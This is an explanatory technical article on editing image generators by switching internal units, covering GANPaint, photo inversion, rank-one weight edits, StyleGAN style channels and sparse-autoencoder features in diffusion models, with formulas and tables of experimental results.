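Doors missed by the segmentation network are unlikely to explain the main result. The published example on a tree shows no new door, and the edit also has a weaker effect near trees and sky in the layer 14 measurements, which don't use that network. But "nearly impossible" allows for rare successes, and these would look even rarer if the network missed odd doors. People could settle the matter by looking at a few hundred of the sky insertions that changed the picture most.

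The best-supported explanation is that the unedited values, especially those at the same position, weaken the edit as it passes through the later layers. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly or measured how much each group of units contributes.

### A later attempt at a door in the sky

Bau told MIT News that after noticing that doors would not appear in the sky, he searched the network's layers for the equivalent of a conditional statement. This led to a method that edits the generator's weights so that a chosen context produces something new in every picture.

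*Rewriting Generative Networks* (Bau, 2020), a set of slides for a talk, describes using this method to put a door in a patch of sky over a rooftop and calls it "a difficult case". This suggests that the obstacle isn't limited to switching units, though we can't tell from one example where in the network it lies.

Other unusual combinations worked at least partly. Bau and colleagues edited a newer church generator, StyleGAN2, to replace domes with either spires or trees. About 92 per cent of the dome pixels changed as intended for spires, but only 49 per cent did for trees. Implausible scenes may be harder to produce, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the spire edit had more freedom to alter the weights. A tree on a tower also has physical support, which a door in the sky lacks.

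### What can a user do to get an implausible scene?

A GANPaint user who clicks on the sky with the door brush will usually see little or no change. Antonio Torralba, who worked on the program, told MIT News that it might draw nothing if a user asked for an object in an impossible location. Clicking again on the same spot won't help, because the second stroke writes the same values as the first. A wider stroke changes more positions and a higher strength setting raises the values, so either is more likely to work, though neither is certain to.

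The surroundings also affect the result when an insertion succeeds. In a kitchen generator, for example, adding a window to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. This helps if the user wants a realistic kitchen, but it is a problem if they want a window that casts no light.

To override the surroundings, a program could replace all 512 units at the chosen positions instead of 20. It could set them to k or copy them from a picture that contains a door, much as Besserve and colleagues copied groups of channels to put a teddy bear in a tree. But the door would no longer adapt to its new location, because the program would have overwritten the values that match it to the scene. A copied door would probably keep the colour, angle and wall of the original picture.

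Editing the weights makes more sense for someone who wants a series of strange pictures, such as churches with trees growing from their towers. For a single picture, it is easier to cut out a door and paste it into the sky with an ordinary image editor.

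## Can the same method edit a real photograph?

Every edit so far started from a picture the generator had made, so the program already had the layer4 values to overwrite. A photograph has no such values, so the program must first find values from which the later layers would reproduce it. Researchers call this task *inversion*, and *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for it.

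There may be no layer4 values that reproduce a given photograph. A colour image of 256×256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, but layer4 holds only 32,768, so the later layers can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. Most of the images they can't produce are meaningless noise, but they also can't produce many ordinary photographs.

Even when suitable values exist, they can be hard to find. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared several inversion methods on 100 pictures made by the church generator, for which the correct latent vectors were known. Adjusting a latent vector step by step until its image matches the target works for small GANs with five layers, but it failed for the 15-layer Progressive GAN. Training an *encoder*, a network that estimates the latent vector from the image, worked only slightly better.

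The researchers did better by training a small network to undo each layer separately, then joining these networks and training them together. The resulting estimates of the layer4 values had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with the true ones, although the latent vector was still inaccurate. The reconstructions became nearly perfect only when the researchers refined the layer4 values instead of searching for an exact latent vector. Switching units requires only the layer4 values, so an editing program doesn't need the latent vector.

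### From a photograph to layer4 values

GANPaint Studio, the 2019 version of GANPaint for photographs, relies on this. MIT CSAIL's *Teaching AI to create visuals with more common sense* announced it as an online demo to which users could upload their own images. The program works in four stages:

1. An encoder estimates the photograph's layer4 values.
2. An optimisation refines the estimate.
3. The user paints a stroke, and the program changes the chosen units there, as it would in a generated image.
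4. A small network adjusts only the later layers, so that the picture outside the stroke matches the photograph.

The encoder is a ResNet-18, a standard network for analysing images. Its training and the refinement both reduce the same error:

L_r = ‖x − f(r)‖₁ + λ Σ_i (1/M_i) ‖F_i(x) − F_i(f(r))‖₁

Here x is the photograph, r the layer4 values, and f(r) the picture that the later layers make from them. The bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences. The first term compares the colours of the two images pixel by pixel. The second compares the activations they produce in VGG, a network trained to classify images, where F_i is one of VGG's layers and M_i the number of features in it. The constant λ is 10. The second term helps because a pixel comparison can heavily penalise a brick wall whose bricks have shifted a little, while VGG's activations are less sensitive to this.

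During the refinement, the program adjusts the outputs of layers 1 to 3 instead of changing the 32,768 layer4 values directly. The generator then computes layer4 from those outputs. This keeps the values closer to combinations that the generator produces itself, which probably also helps later edits work.

For generated images, Bau and colleagues report a correlation of about 99.9 per cent between the recovered values and the true ones, and the reconstructions look identical to the originals. A photograph has no true values, so the researchers could only compare the pictures. They call their reconstructions of photographs "far from perfect". The rough colours and shapes are right, but the details differ and some objects are missing. The 99.9 per cent correlation therefore shows only that the search works when there is an exact answer to find.

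A generator reproduces photographs of other kinds of scenes less accurately. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, the bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet, and the church generator made indoor scenes look like outdoor ones.

### Making the rest of the picture match

If the program stopped after the third stage, a user who added a dome to a photograph of a church would get the dome on a slightly different church. The fourth stage is meant to bring back the original building.

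The photo-editing method leaves the early layers unchanged, because they determine which objects appear and where, and adjusts the later layers, which draw edges, colours and texture. According to the paper's formula, it adjusts the last five layers, but the paper also says the adjusted layers cover four grid sizes, which would mean starting at about layer 7.

In the adjusted part, the program multiplies each layer's output by 1 + δ_i. The adjustment δ_i contains a separate number for every unit at every position. For example, an activation of 4 with an adjustment of 0.05 becomes 4.2. A small network, R, produces all of these numbers. It takes no input, and the program trains it from scratch for each edit by reducing this loss:

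L = ‖(f′(r_e) − x) ⊙ (1 − mask)‖₁ + λ_reg Σ_i ‖δ_i‖²

Here r_e stands for the edited layer4 values, and f′ for the later layers with their adjustments. The mask is 1 inside the user's stroke and 0 outside, so the first term counts differences from the photograph only outside the stroke, and the new object can appear inside it. The second term penalises large adjustments, and the researchers set its weight, λ_reg, to 0.1.

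The first term also penalises changes that an edit should make outside the stroke. For example, if a new kitchen window adds a reflection to a tabletop outside the stroke, the loss favours removing the reflection. If a new door extends beyond the stroke, the loss favours restoring the wall there. A wider stroke would avoid this, but it would replace more of the photograph with the generator's approximation.

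An alternative to R is to retrain the weights of the later layers until they reproduce the photograph. Bau and colleagues found that this made the generator too sensitive to small changes in the layer4 values and caused visible faults. They still use retrained weights for a live preview, because the program can fit them once when the user uploads the picture and then show the effect of each stroke immediately.

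The final version requires 1,000 training steps per edit, which take less than 30 seconds on one graphics processor. The researchers measured how closely it can match a photograph using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared error between two images on a logarithmic scale. A higher PSNR means a closer match. On unedited pictures, it averaged 30.6 after 1,000 steps and 24.6 after 100, which correspond to typical errors of about 7.5 and 15 on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255. Stopping after 100 steps would cut the wait to about three seconds but double the error.

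### Did people prefer the result?

The program could also have cut the new object out of the generated picture and blended it into the photograph with an ordinary image-editing method. Bau and colleagues compared GANPaint Studio with four such methods and with two simpler uses of the generator. They recruited 206 online workers and collected 1,200 judgements for each alternative on 20 edited images. In each comparison, a worker chose the picture in which the object fitted the photograph more realistically.

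| Alternative | Share of judgements preferring it to GANPaint Studio |
|---|---|
| Colour transfer | 16.8% |
| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |
| Generator without adaptation | 37.4% |
| Generator with retrained weights | 33.1% |

Laplacian blending, which merges two pictures separately at several levels of detail, came closest to GANPaint Studio. GANPaint Studio won 52.8 per cent of the 1,200 comparisons between them. This lead is very weak, because even if all the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points either way, just enough to include a tie.

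The judgements weren't independent, because each of the 20 images accounts for about 60 of them, and some images probably suited one method better than others. If the share preferring Laplacian blending typically varied by 15 points from image to image, the margin of error would be about 7 points. The leads over Poisson blending and error-tolerant compositing would then also be uncertain, but those over colour transfer and both simpler uses of the generator would still hold.

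The test may also have favoured the alternatives. Before choosing, workers saw the unadapted generator's version of the edited region as an example of what to insert. The researchers note that this could have raised the unadapted generator's score. It may also have helped the blending methods, since they copy pixels from the same picture.

The comparison with blending methods tests only how well the new object fits into the photograph. It provides little evidence about switching units, because the same unit edit produced the object every time. Laplacian blending did almost as well as the adaptation, without training a network for each edit. The adaptation can still be worthwhile where an object needs a sharp outline. In one example, it kept the edges of a new dome crisp, whereas the blending methods have no way to distinguish boundaries that should be sharp from those that should be smooth.

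### What the generator leaves out

When the church generator reconstructs a photograph, people and vehicles tend to disappear. Bau and colleagues checked which objects a generator omits by running the segmentation network on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs and comparing the average area of each of the 336 object classes. People, cars and fences covered less of the generated church scenes than of the photographs. The bedroom generator produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps, and the kitchen generator produced too few chairs and extractor hoods.

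The researchers summarised these differences in a single number, the *Fréchet Segmentation Distance*:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

μ lists the average pixel count of every class, and Σ records how much the counts vary and which rise and fall together. The subscripts g and t stand for generated and training images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula is the same as for FID, but it uses pixel counts for named objects, so one can see which objects cause a high score.

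For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP (a weaker GAN), 85.2 for the Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN (Karras and colleagues' next design). Two random samples of bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, so sampling alone can't explain StyleGAN's distance. StyleGAN generated about the right amount of bed and curtain, but still too few doors, wardrobes and people.

A low pixel count doesn't prove that an object is absent, because the segmentation network might fail to recognise a badly drawn person. Bau and colleagues therefore also inverted photographs that contained the missing objects. The reconstructions omitted large human figures rather than distorting or blurring them, and the scene looked as if nobody had been standing there. The parallel lines of a fence also disappeared.

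The researchers conclude that the generator can't draw these objects. Its later layers can make any picture that the whole generator can make, given the right layer4 values. The search finds such values almost perfectly for generated images, so if it can't reproduce a person, probably no layer4 values can.

This argument holds only if the search works as well on photographs of people as on generated images. But the encoder was trained on generated images, which rarely contain people, and the search penalises values far from the encoder's first estimate. It could therefore miss unusual values that would produce a person. The reconstructions are better evidence of what the generator normally leaves out than of what its later layers cannot produce.

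It isn't clear why a generator omits some objects and not others, and Bau and colleagues leave the question open. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since people are more common than fountains in the church photographs. A church without people still looks real, while a malformed person makes the picture look fake, so training against the discriminator may favor leaving people out.

Whether GANPaint Studio preserves an object in a photograph depends on where the user paints. A parked car outside the stroke stays in the picture, because the adaptation matches those pixels to the photograph. If the stroke covers the car, the adaptation doesn't preserve it, and the generator's version of the scene probably won't include one. The user can't add a car or a sign, because the church generator hasn't learned to draw them. A generator trained on other scenes may help, since the one for conference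 rooms has units for people. All of these generators also limit the result to 256×256 pixels, far fewer than a phone camera records.

Newer models still leave things out. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares photographs with pictures from popular image generators without relying on a fixed list of objects. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns its own features and keeps only a few active at once. The comparison finds some concepts that the generators draw too rarely and others that they draw too often.

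### Better copies, harder edits

Most later work on GAN inversion uses StyleGAN, whose layers all receive the same *style vector* of 512 numbers. One vector can rarely reproduce a photograph exactly. An inversion method can make a more accurate copy by giving each layer its own vector (18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers for a 1024×1024 image) or by setting the feature maps directly, as GANPaint Studio does. However, the extra numbers also allow combinations that the generator never produces itself, and edits work less well on those.

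In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) call this the *distortion-editability tradeoff*. They trained two encoders, one free to use any vectors and the other pushed towards vectors that StyleGAN produces. The restricted encoder copied church photographs less accurately, with an error of 0.13 against 0.09 for the other. But when 87 people compared edited pictures of faces, cars and horses, they found the restricted encoder's pictures more realistic 82 to 87 per cent of the time.

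The problem is worse for feature maps, because they store so much of the original picture. *The Devil is in the Details* (Bobkov, Titov and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder that sets 512 feature maps of 64×64 positions, or 64 times as many values as layer4 has. The encoder copies even fine details, but if the feature maps stay the same during an edit, the picture may develop faults or the edit may not work at all. The team therefore trained a second network to rewrite the feature maps for each edit. Nobody has pairs of photographs from before and after such edits, so the team made training pairs with StyleGAN, using an older encoder whose copies are rough but easy to edit.

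Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) change the generator's weights instead, in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*. They first find a single style vector that produces a similar face, then retrain StyleGAN2 slightly until that vector produces the face in the photograph. Their average squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.05 for the encoder by Tov and colleagues. They dispute the GANPaint Studio paper's claim that retraining the weights causes unrealistic faults, because their retrained generators could still change a person's age, pose or expression.

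Both findings may be right. Roich and colleagues used a newer generator and mostly portraits, and they edited by moving the style vector instead of switching units. They also started from a vector in the region where StyleGAN responds best to edits. Their results show that a generator can be retrained without spoiling it, but they don't show that retraining would have worked for door units in the Progressive GAN.

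Retraining is also slow. In *MambaStyle*, Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) compared 13 inversion methods on faces. Pivotal tuning took 124 seconds per image, compared with 0.023 seconds for their own encoder.

Their comparison measures editing by FID, which can also get worse when a picture loses details of the original. The results therefore may not contradict the trade-off, even though the encoder by Tov and colleagues, designed for editing, has the worst score on all three editing tests, while the method by Bobkov and colleagues copies photographs far more accurately and has some of the best editing scores. Tov and colleagues had already found that FID can differ from human judgement. For edited faces, the unrestricted encoder had the better FID, but about 86 per cent of respondents preferred the restricted one.

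Lopez and colleagues and the survey *Image Inversion* (2025) still describe existing methods as having difficulty balancing accurate copies, good edits and speed. Diffusion models involve a related compromise. The inversion method in *SSI-DM* (2026) skips the unstable first part of the process, but skipping too little leaves visible faults, and skipping too much makes the picture less like the original.

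Much of the progress has also been on portraits, which are easier to copy than scenes. The restricted encoder's error was 0.05 for faces and 0.13 for churches, so the best results for faces don't reliably predict how well these methods would copy a street with a church, trees and parked cars.

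## Are single units the best thing to switch?

Switching whole units works cleanly if each object has units of its own and each unit belongs to only one object, but often neither is true. Many units can match the same object, as they do for sofas in the living-room generator, and one unit can match several objects. For example, one living-room unit is active on both sofas and ceilings, so switching it off could damage either.

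A unit is *polysemantic* if it is active for several unrelated things. A representation is *distributed* if an object depends on the values of many units and no single unit corresponds to it. A common explanation for both is that a network has to represent more things than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping combinations of units.

Suppose two units have the values 2 and 1 on a wall, and 1 and 2 on a watermark. Both units are active in both places, so zeroing either one to remove the watermark also changes the wall. But doubling the second value and subtracting the first gives 0 on the wall and 3 on the watermark, so an edit that depends on this combination could change the watermark and leave the wall alone. Researchers call such a weighted combination a *direction*, and a single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero.

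### Rewriting a layer along one direction

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues choose a direction of this kind and change the generator's weights along it. They treat a layer as a memory that uses a key to look up what to draw. The *key*, k, is the list of unit values at one position, and the *value*, v, is the 3×3 pattern that the layer produces around that position. In the paper's example, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 256×3×3 = 2,304. The layer's weights form a matrix W that turns the key into the value, so v = Wk.

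To change what the layer draws for a chosen key k\*, the method adds a correction to the weights:

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k\*

C records how strongly the units are active together over a large sample of ordinary keys. The direction d is a list of 512 numbers, and Λ is a list of 2,304. At a position with key k, the correction adds Λ times dᵀk to Wk. The single number dᵀk measures how strongly the direction is present at that position, so when it is 0, the correction changes nothing there.

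If the memory held only the wall and the watermark, the formula would give a multiple of (−1, 2), the combination in the example. A real layer handles far more than 512 different keys, so any direction changes the values of some other keys. The formula gives the direction that changes them least, measured by total squared error.

The correction is a *rank-one* update, meaning that every row of the matrix Λdᵀ is a multiple of the list d. W has about 1.2 million weights, but once d is fixed, only the 2,304 numbers in Λ can vary. The program finds them by optimization, because a real layer also has nonlinear steps.

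Restricting the change to a few directions makes the edit more accurate and alters the rest of the picture less. The dome-to-spire edit used ten directions in one layer and changed about 92 per cent of the dome pixels as intended. The rest of the picture hardly changed, scoring 0.02 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical images. Adjusting the same layer without restricting the direction changed 81 per cent of the dome pixels as intended, and LPIPS rose to 0.29. Retraining all the generator's weights changed 41 per cent as intended, with an LPIPS of 0.36.

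A user specifies an edit by copying an object from one generated picture, pasting it into another and marking a few more places where the change should apply. The program then takes about eight seconds on one graphics processor.

Zeroing units is closely related to the rank-one edit. Setting 30 units to zero everywhere has the same effect on the next layer as zeroing 30 columns of its weight matrix, which is a rank-30 change. The rank-one edit can instead adjust all 512 columns by small amounts in fixed proportions.

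### Text that 60 units don't fully remove

Bau and colleagues compared the two methods on a StyleGAN2 church generator. Some of its pictures contain imitation stock-photo watermarks, either across the middle or as text along the bottom. The researchers marked the text in ten generated images and picked the 60 units most closely associated with it. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images after each edit.

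| | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one weight edit | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 30 units removed all the text in the middle and about three-quarters of the text at the bottom. Zeroing 60 removed only a little more and began to distort the scene, as ablating many units usually does. The weight edit removed all the visible text and, in the example pictures, changed little else.

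The counts alone don't separate the methods very well, since a difference of four in a thousand images could be due to chance. A generator that still produced text in 3 of every 1,000 images would pass this test about one time in twenty. The more important advantage is that the weight edit leaves the churches intact, but the paper supports this only with examples. It gives LPIPS scores for the domes but not for the watermark edits.

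The weight edit also depended on the unit edit, because its target was an image from which zeroing 30 units had removed the watermark. The rank-one update then generalized better than the unit edit, since it also removed text that zeroing those units had left behind. This suggests that the watermark depends on a combination of units, some of which also help to draw the church. A better list of units might have narrowed the gap, because the researchers ranked them from only ten images and didn't search for the units with the largest causal effect.

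Weight edits can also make changes that would be hard to describe as a list of units. One edit, along ten directions, removes trees in front of buildings, but the generator can still draw trees beside them. In another, Bau and colleagues reversed the link between windows and reflections in a kitchen generator, so that adding a window made the tabletops duller. They produced the training examples by switching window units on and off in 15 scenes.

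However, directions don't always remove an object completely. An edit along three directions erased most of the glasses from generated portraits but left some of the side pieces and the distortion from the lenses. Similarly, chair legs remained after GANPaint Studio switched off chair units.

### Turning a whole feature map up or down

StyleGAN2 has another set of values that a program can change. Each layer uses the style vector to compute a number for every feature map, and in effect multiplies the whole map by that number. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) calls these numbers *style channels*. A generator of 1024×1024 images has 6,048 of them for its feature maps. Another 3,040 affect the steps that produce colours, but Wu and colleagues found no local effects from those.

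They used two scores to measure how well the style channels separate 31 attributes of faces, such as smiling and grey hair. The first, *disentanglement*, is 1 if each number in a representation carries information about at most one attribute, so low disentanglement corresponds to polysemanticity. The second, *completeness*, is 1 if each attribute depends on at most one number, so a distributed representation scores low.

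| | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Style vector | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The style channels do best on both, but the scores measure how well attributes can be predicted from the numbers, not what happens when a program changes them. Wu and colleagues also didn't score unit activations, so the table doesn't show whether style channels separate attributes better than units do.

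To find channels that affect a particular region, such as hair or a bed, they calculated how much each pixel would change if the channel changed slightly. For each of 1,000 images, they marked the most affected pixels, choosing as many as the region contained, and measured the overlap:

overlap score = (affected pixels inside the region) / (pixels in the region)²

Squaring the denominator favours small regions. On the 32×32 grid used for this search, a channel that covers 8 of an ear's 10 squares scores 0.08, while one that covers 80 of the hair's 100 squares scores 0.008. A channel counts as local if the same region scores highest in most images and no other region does so more than half as often.

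This search resembles dissection, but it measures the channel's effect on the picture instead of its activity. A channel that is active on hair without affecting it wouldn't qualify. However, the search measures only the effects of very small changes, which don't always predict the effect of a large one.

In the face generator, 31 per cent of the channels were local, compared with 15 per cent for cars and 8 per cent for bedrooms. The comparison is rough because the models differ in image size, but the bedroom figure suggests that the method may be less useful for scenes.

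### From a few examples to one channel

A second search starts from 10 to 30 pictures that show the desired attribute. For each channel, the program calculates how many standard deviations its value in each example lies from the generator's overall average. The channel's score is the size of the average deviation divided by the spread of the deviations. If a channel is typically 2 standard deviations above average in grey-haired portraits, with a spread of 0.5, it scores 4. A channel that is very high in some examples and low in others scores much less.

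Wu and colleagues first tested this search with 1,000 examples of each of 26 attributes, examining the top 30 channels for each attribute. They found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own for 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick and eyeglasses. The top-ranked channel worked for 14 of those 16. They found no such channel for the other ten attributes, such as youth and high cheekbones. Youth involves skin, hair and other features, so one channel may not be enough to control it.

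To compare the side effects of different methods, they introduced *Attribute Dependency*. The program edits pictures until a classifier's score for the target attribute changes by a fixed amount, and other classifiers then measure what else has changed:

mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σ_{i≠t} Δl_i / σ(l_i)]

Here t is the target, k is the number of other attributes, Δl_i is the change in the score for attribute i, and σ(l_i) is the usual spread of that score. If an edit adds lipstick and changes the scores for smiling, age and hair colour by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 of their usual spreads, the mean-AD is 0.3. A lower value means fewer side effects.

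At every strength tested, single style channels had a lower mean-AD for gender, grey hair and lipstick than GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, which edit along broader directions. But the comparison includes only these three attributes, and the classifiers have biases. Wu and colleagues note, for example, that a lipstick classifier may fail to recognise lipstick on a man. They reduced this problem by measuring changes in the scores instead of their absolute values.

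### Why a style channel can't place a window

A style channel multiplies every position of a feature map by the same number, while insertion sets chosen positions to a fixed value. Suppose a window unit has the values 0, 1 and 4 at three positions. Doubling the style channel gives 0, 2 and 8. Inserting 5 at the first position gives 5, 1 and 4.

Scaling can therefore strengthen a pattern already in the map, but it can't create one where the value is 0. It also affects all the windows at once, so a user can't enlarge one without changing the others. Setting the style channel to zero has roughly the same effect as ablating the unit over the whole grid.

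Choosing a position matters less in portraits, where each face has one mouth and one head of hair, always in about the same place, so a user who wants lipstick doesn't need to specify where. In a church scene, a user may want to remove one tree and keep another, which a style channel can't do on its own.

### Half a goatee

Even on faces, a single style channel may not be enough. In *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show a channel that adds an incomplete goatee because its feature map is active in only part of the beard area. Increasing the scale strengthens the hair in that part but doesn't fill the gaps.

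Wang and colleagues combine several style channels with a correction to their feature maps. They call each such group a *control unit*, although it contains many units in the usual sense. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the channels with a large share of their influence in the target region, averaged over 10,000 images. The minimum share is usually between 10 and 20 per cent.
2. Take a direction that changes the attribute, even if it also changes other things, and discard its entries for all channels outside this group. The difference between one picture with the attribute and one without it can be enough.
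3. Train a replacement set of style values for the previous layer that makes the selected feature maps high throughout the region and close to zero elsewhere. The same values then work for every picture.
4. Recompute only the selected maps, usually with an equal mix of the original and replacement values, and move their style channels along the shortened direction.

They find the channels by how each one changes the picture because, in their experience, matching active regions often fails for small features such as eyes and on coarse grids. Dissection at layer4 may have the same problem, since its grid is coarse.

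The researchers tested the method on 3,000 generated faces per attribute. An edit counted as successful if it changed the classifier's score by the required amount and the face still looked realistic. *Region purity* is the share of the squared pixel change that falls inside the target region.

| | InterFaceGAN | One style channel | Control unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: fringe | 95% | 78% | 97% |
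| Success: bushy eyebrows | 96% | 84% | 93% |
| Success: black hair | 93% | 58% | 84% |
| Region purity: fringe | 69% | 77% | 91% |
| Region purity: bushy eyebrows | 5% | 31% | 58% |
| Region purity: black hair | 52% | 78% | 86% |

Control units had the highest region purity for all three attributes and succeeded more often than a single channel. They also had the lowest mean-AD, at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.14, although the single channel was close at 0.25, 0.11 and 0.16. Even so, 42 per cent of the change from the eyebrow edit fell outside the eyebrows.

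The purity is high partly because the method confines the selected maps to the target region. The single-channel results may also be too low, because the test used only the top-ranked channel. Wu and colleagues had found eight channels for fringes, each for a different style, so a single channel could hardly produce every style.

### Do more channels make an edit cleaner?

*Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (Yan, Zhao and Shen, 2023) compares edits of one channel with edits of several. One channel was enough for lipstick, the same one that Wu and colleagues found. For eyeglasses, using several channels doubled the effect on the target, from 2.61 to 5.28 on the classifier's normalized scale. It also doubled the average effect on other attributes, from 0.35 to 0.71, so the edit was stronger but no more selective.

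The result also depends on which channels are changed and how the changes are balanced. When Yan and colleagues changed channels in three layers at once to edit a beard, the face became badly distorted. Changing several channels to edit grey hair also failed in some cases. They call balancing several channels an open problem. A list of 20 units raises the same problem, because some may need a stronger change than others. The 2018 search for causal units used separate weights for this, but it was designed to find the largest effect on the object rather than the fewest side effects.

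One of the paper's comparisons is doubtful. The paper reports that the method of Wu and colleagues fails to find channels for eyeglasses, but Wu and colleagues list four in their own paper, including two of the three that Yan and colleagues found. The failed test may have used a poor choice from that list, so it is weak evidence that no suitable channels existed.

### Matching the edit to the task

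The methods differ in where they act and in how much preparation a new kind of edit requires.

| | What changes | Where it takes effect | What a new edit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Activations in one picture | At positions the user chooses | A ranked list of units for the object |
| Rank-one update | Weights of one layer | In matching places in every picture | A target example, marked regions and a short optimization |
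| Style channel | The scale of one feature map | Wherever that map is active | 10 to 30 example pictures |
| Control unit | Several scales and feature maps | Throughout one region, such as the hair | A rough direction and a training run |

Units are the best choice for adding a door at a particular place in one picture, and they need no retraining. They also work in generators without style channels, such as the Progressive GAN. The weight edit is better for a detail that should change in every picture, like a watermark. Style channels suit adjustments to faces, and a control unit can help when one channel affects only part of the region.

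Units also have an advantage for research, because ablating them gives fairly direct evidence of whether the original generator depends on them. A weight edit can add a new pattern that covers the watermark without changing whatever produced it, so it shows that the generator's behaviour can change but provides less evidence of how the generator worked before.

No one seems to have compared all these methods on the same objects in scenes. The tree test from Bau and colleagues' 2020 study would be a good place to start. Researchers could remove trees from a StyleGAN2 church generator with 20 units, a rank-one update, a style channel and a control unit, adjusting each edit until half the tree pixels disappeared. They could then measure LPIPS outside the original tree regions. If the rank-one update changed the buildings much less than the 20 units did, that would be good evidence that the generator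 stores trees along directions that each involve several units. Sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions at once, would be worth adding to the test.

The methods also work well together. In the watermark experiment, switching units produced one clean example, and the weight edit then applied the same change to the whole generator. Someone removing an unwanted object from thousands of pictures could start the same way, by trying lists of units on a few pictures until one list gives a clean result.

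## Does the method work in today's image generators?

Most current text-to-image generators are diffusion models. The method carries over to them, although researchers now usually switch learned combinations of units instead of single units. Switching these combinations can add an object or change its material at a chosen place in the picture. Deleting an object is less reliable, and there is little evidence that these edits do better than simpler ones. Researchers need access to a model's internal values, so they use models that anyone can download. The models in the main studies date from 2022 to 2024.

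### One picture, many steps

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) divides a typical diffusion model into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network starts from random noise and refines a compressed version of the image step by step. A decoder turns the result into pixels. The denoising network takes about 50 steps in older versions of Stable Diffusion, but one to four in SDXL Turbo, a faster model derived from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

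The denoising network in these models is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid of values and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through *cross-attention*, which lets each grid position take in information from the words relevant to it. SDXL Turbo has 11 blocks of layers that do this. Everything in the Progressive GAN passes through layer4, but in SDXL Turbo a program can remove "laptop" from one block while the other ten still receive the word.

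An edit also has to act at the right step. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They tested 290 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 steps per picture. When the prompt changed at step 9, one picture in ten differed from the original by an LPIPS distance of more than 0.63 in the edited region. At step 39, when the picture was almost settled, the corresponding figure was only 0.04.

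### From units to learned features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that looks for useful directions in a layer's activations. Let a be the list of activations at one grid position. The SAE first computes a code s, then rebuilds a from it:

- Encoding: s = TopK(W_enc(a − b) + c)
- Decoding: â = b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_nf_n

TopK keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. The encoder also sets any negative entries to zero. Each f is a *feature*, a direction with one weight per unit, and its entry in s gives its strength at that position. There are more features than units, but only a few are active at once. Training adjusts W_enc, b, c and the features to make the squared error ‖a − â‖² small, without specifying which objects the features should represent.

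The earlier example of two units shows why this could help. Their values are (2, 1) on a wall and (1, 2) on a watermark. Where a watermark covers a wall, the two patterns might add up to (3, 3). Zeroing the second unit gives (3, 0), which matches neither pattern. If the SAE has learned the two patterns as features, subtracting the watermark feature gives (2, 1), the plain wall.

To switch on feature j, a program adds a multiple of it to the activations at the chosen positions:

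a′ = a + A·f_j

A is the strength, which can vary by position. The edit resembles inserting a unit, except that it adds to the existing values instead of replacing them. To ablate the feature, the program subtracts exactly what the feature contributes, so A = −s_j. A more negative strength pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

### What the features do in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler, David Bau and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SDXL Turbo. They tested each of the 11 blocks in turn and chose the four that changed the pictures most when switched off. For 1.5 million prompts, they recorded what each block added to its input at every position of a 16×16 grid, which gave 384 million lists of 1,280 numbers per block. Each SAE in the main tests has 5,120 features and keeps 160 of them active at each position.

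The researchers built an editor, SAEPaint, in which a user paints a region and sets the strength of a feature there. The four blocks have different roles:

- Features in down.2.1 mostly affect the composition of the scene.
- Features in up.0.0 add local details, such as ears or buttons, and work best where the surroundings already suit them.
- Features in up.0.1 change colour, texture and style.
- Features in mid.0 have subtle effects that are hard to describe.

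They measured side effects by turning features up and down in pictures where they were already active. At a strength of 5, features in up.0.1 changed the colours of pixels in the active region by 69 on average, on a scale that runs to 765, and those outside it by 22. For down.2.1 the figures were 101 and 79, so an edit to the composition alters much of the picture. (The caption of the paper's table lists the two regions in the opposite order, but only this order agrees with the text.)

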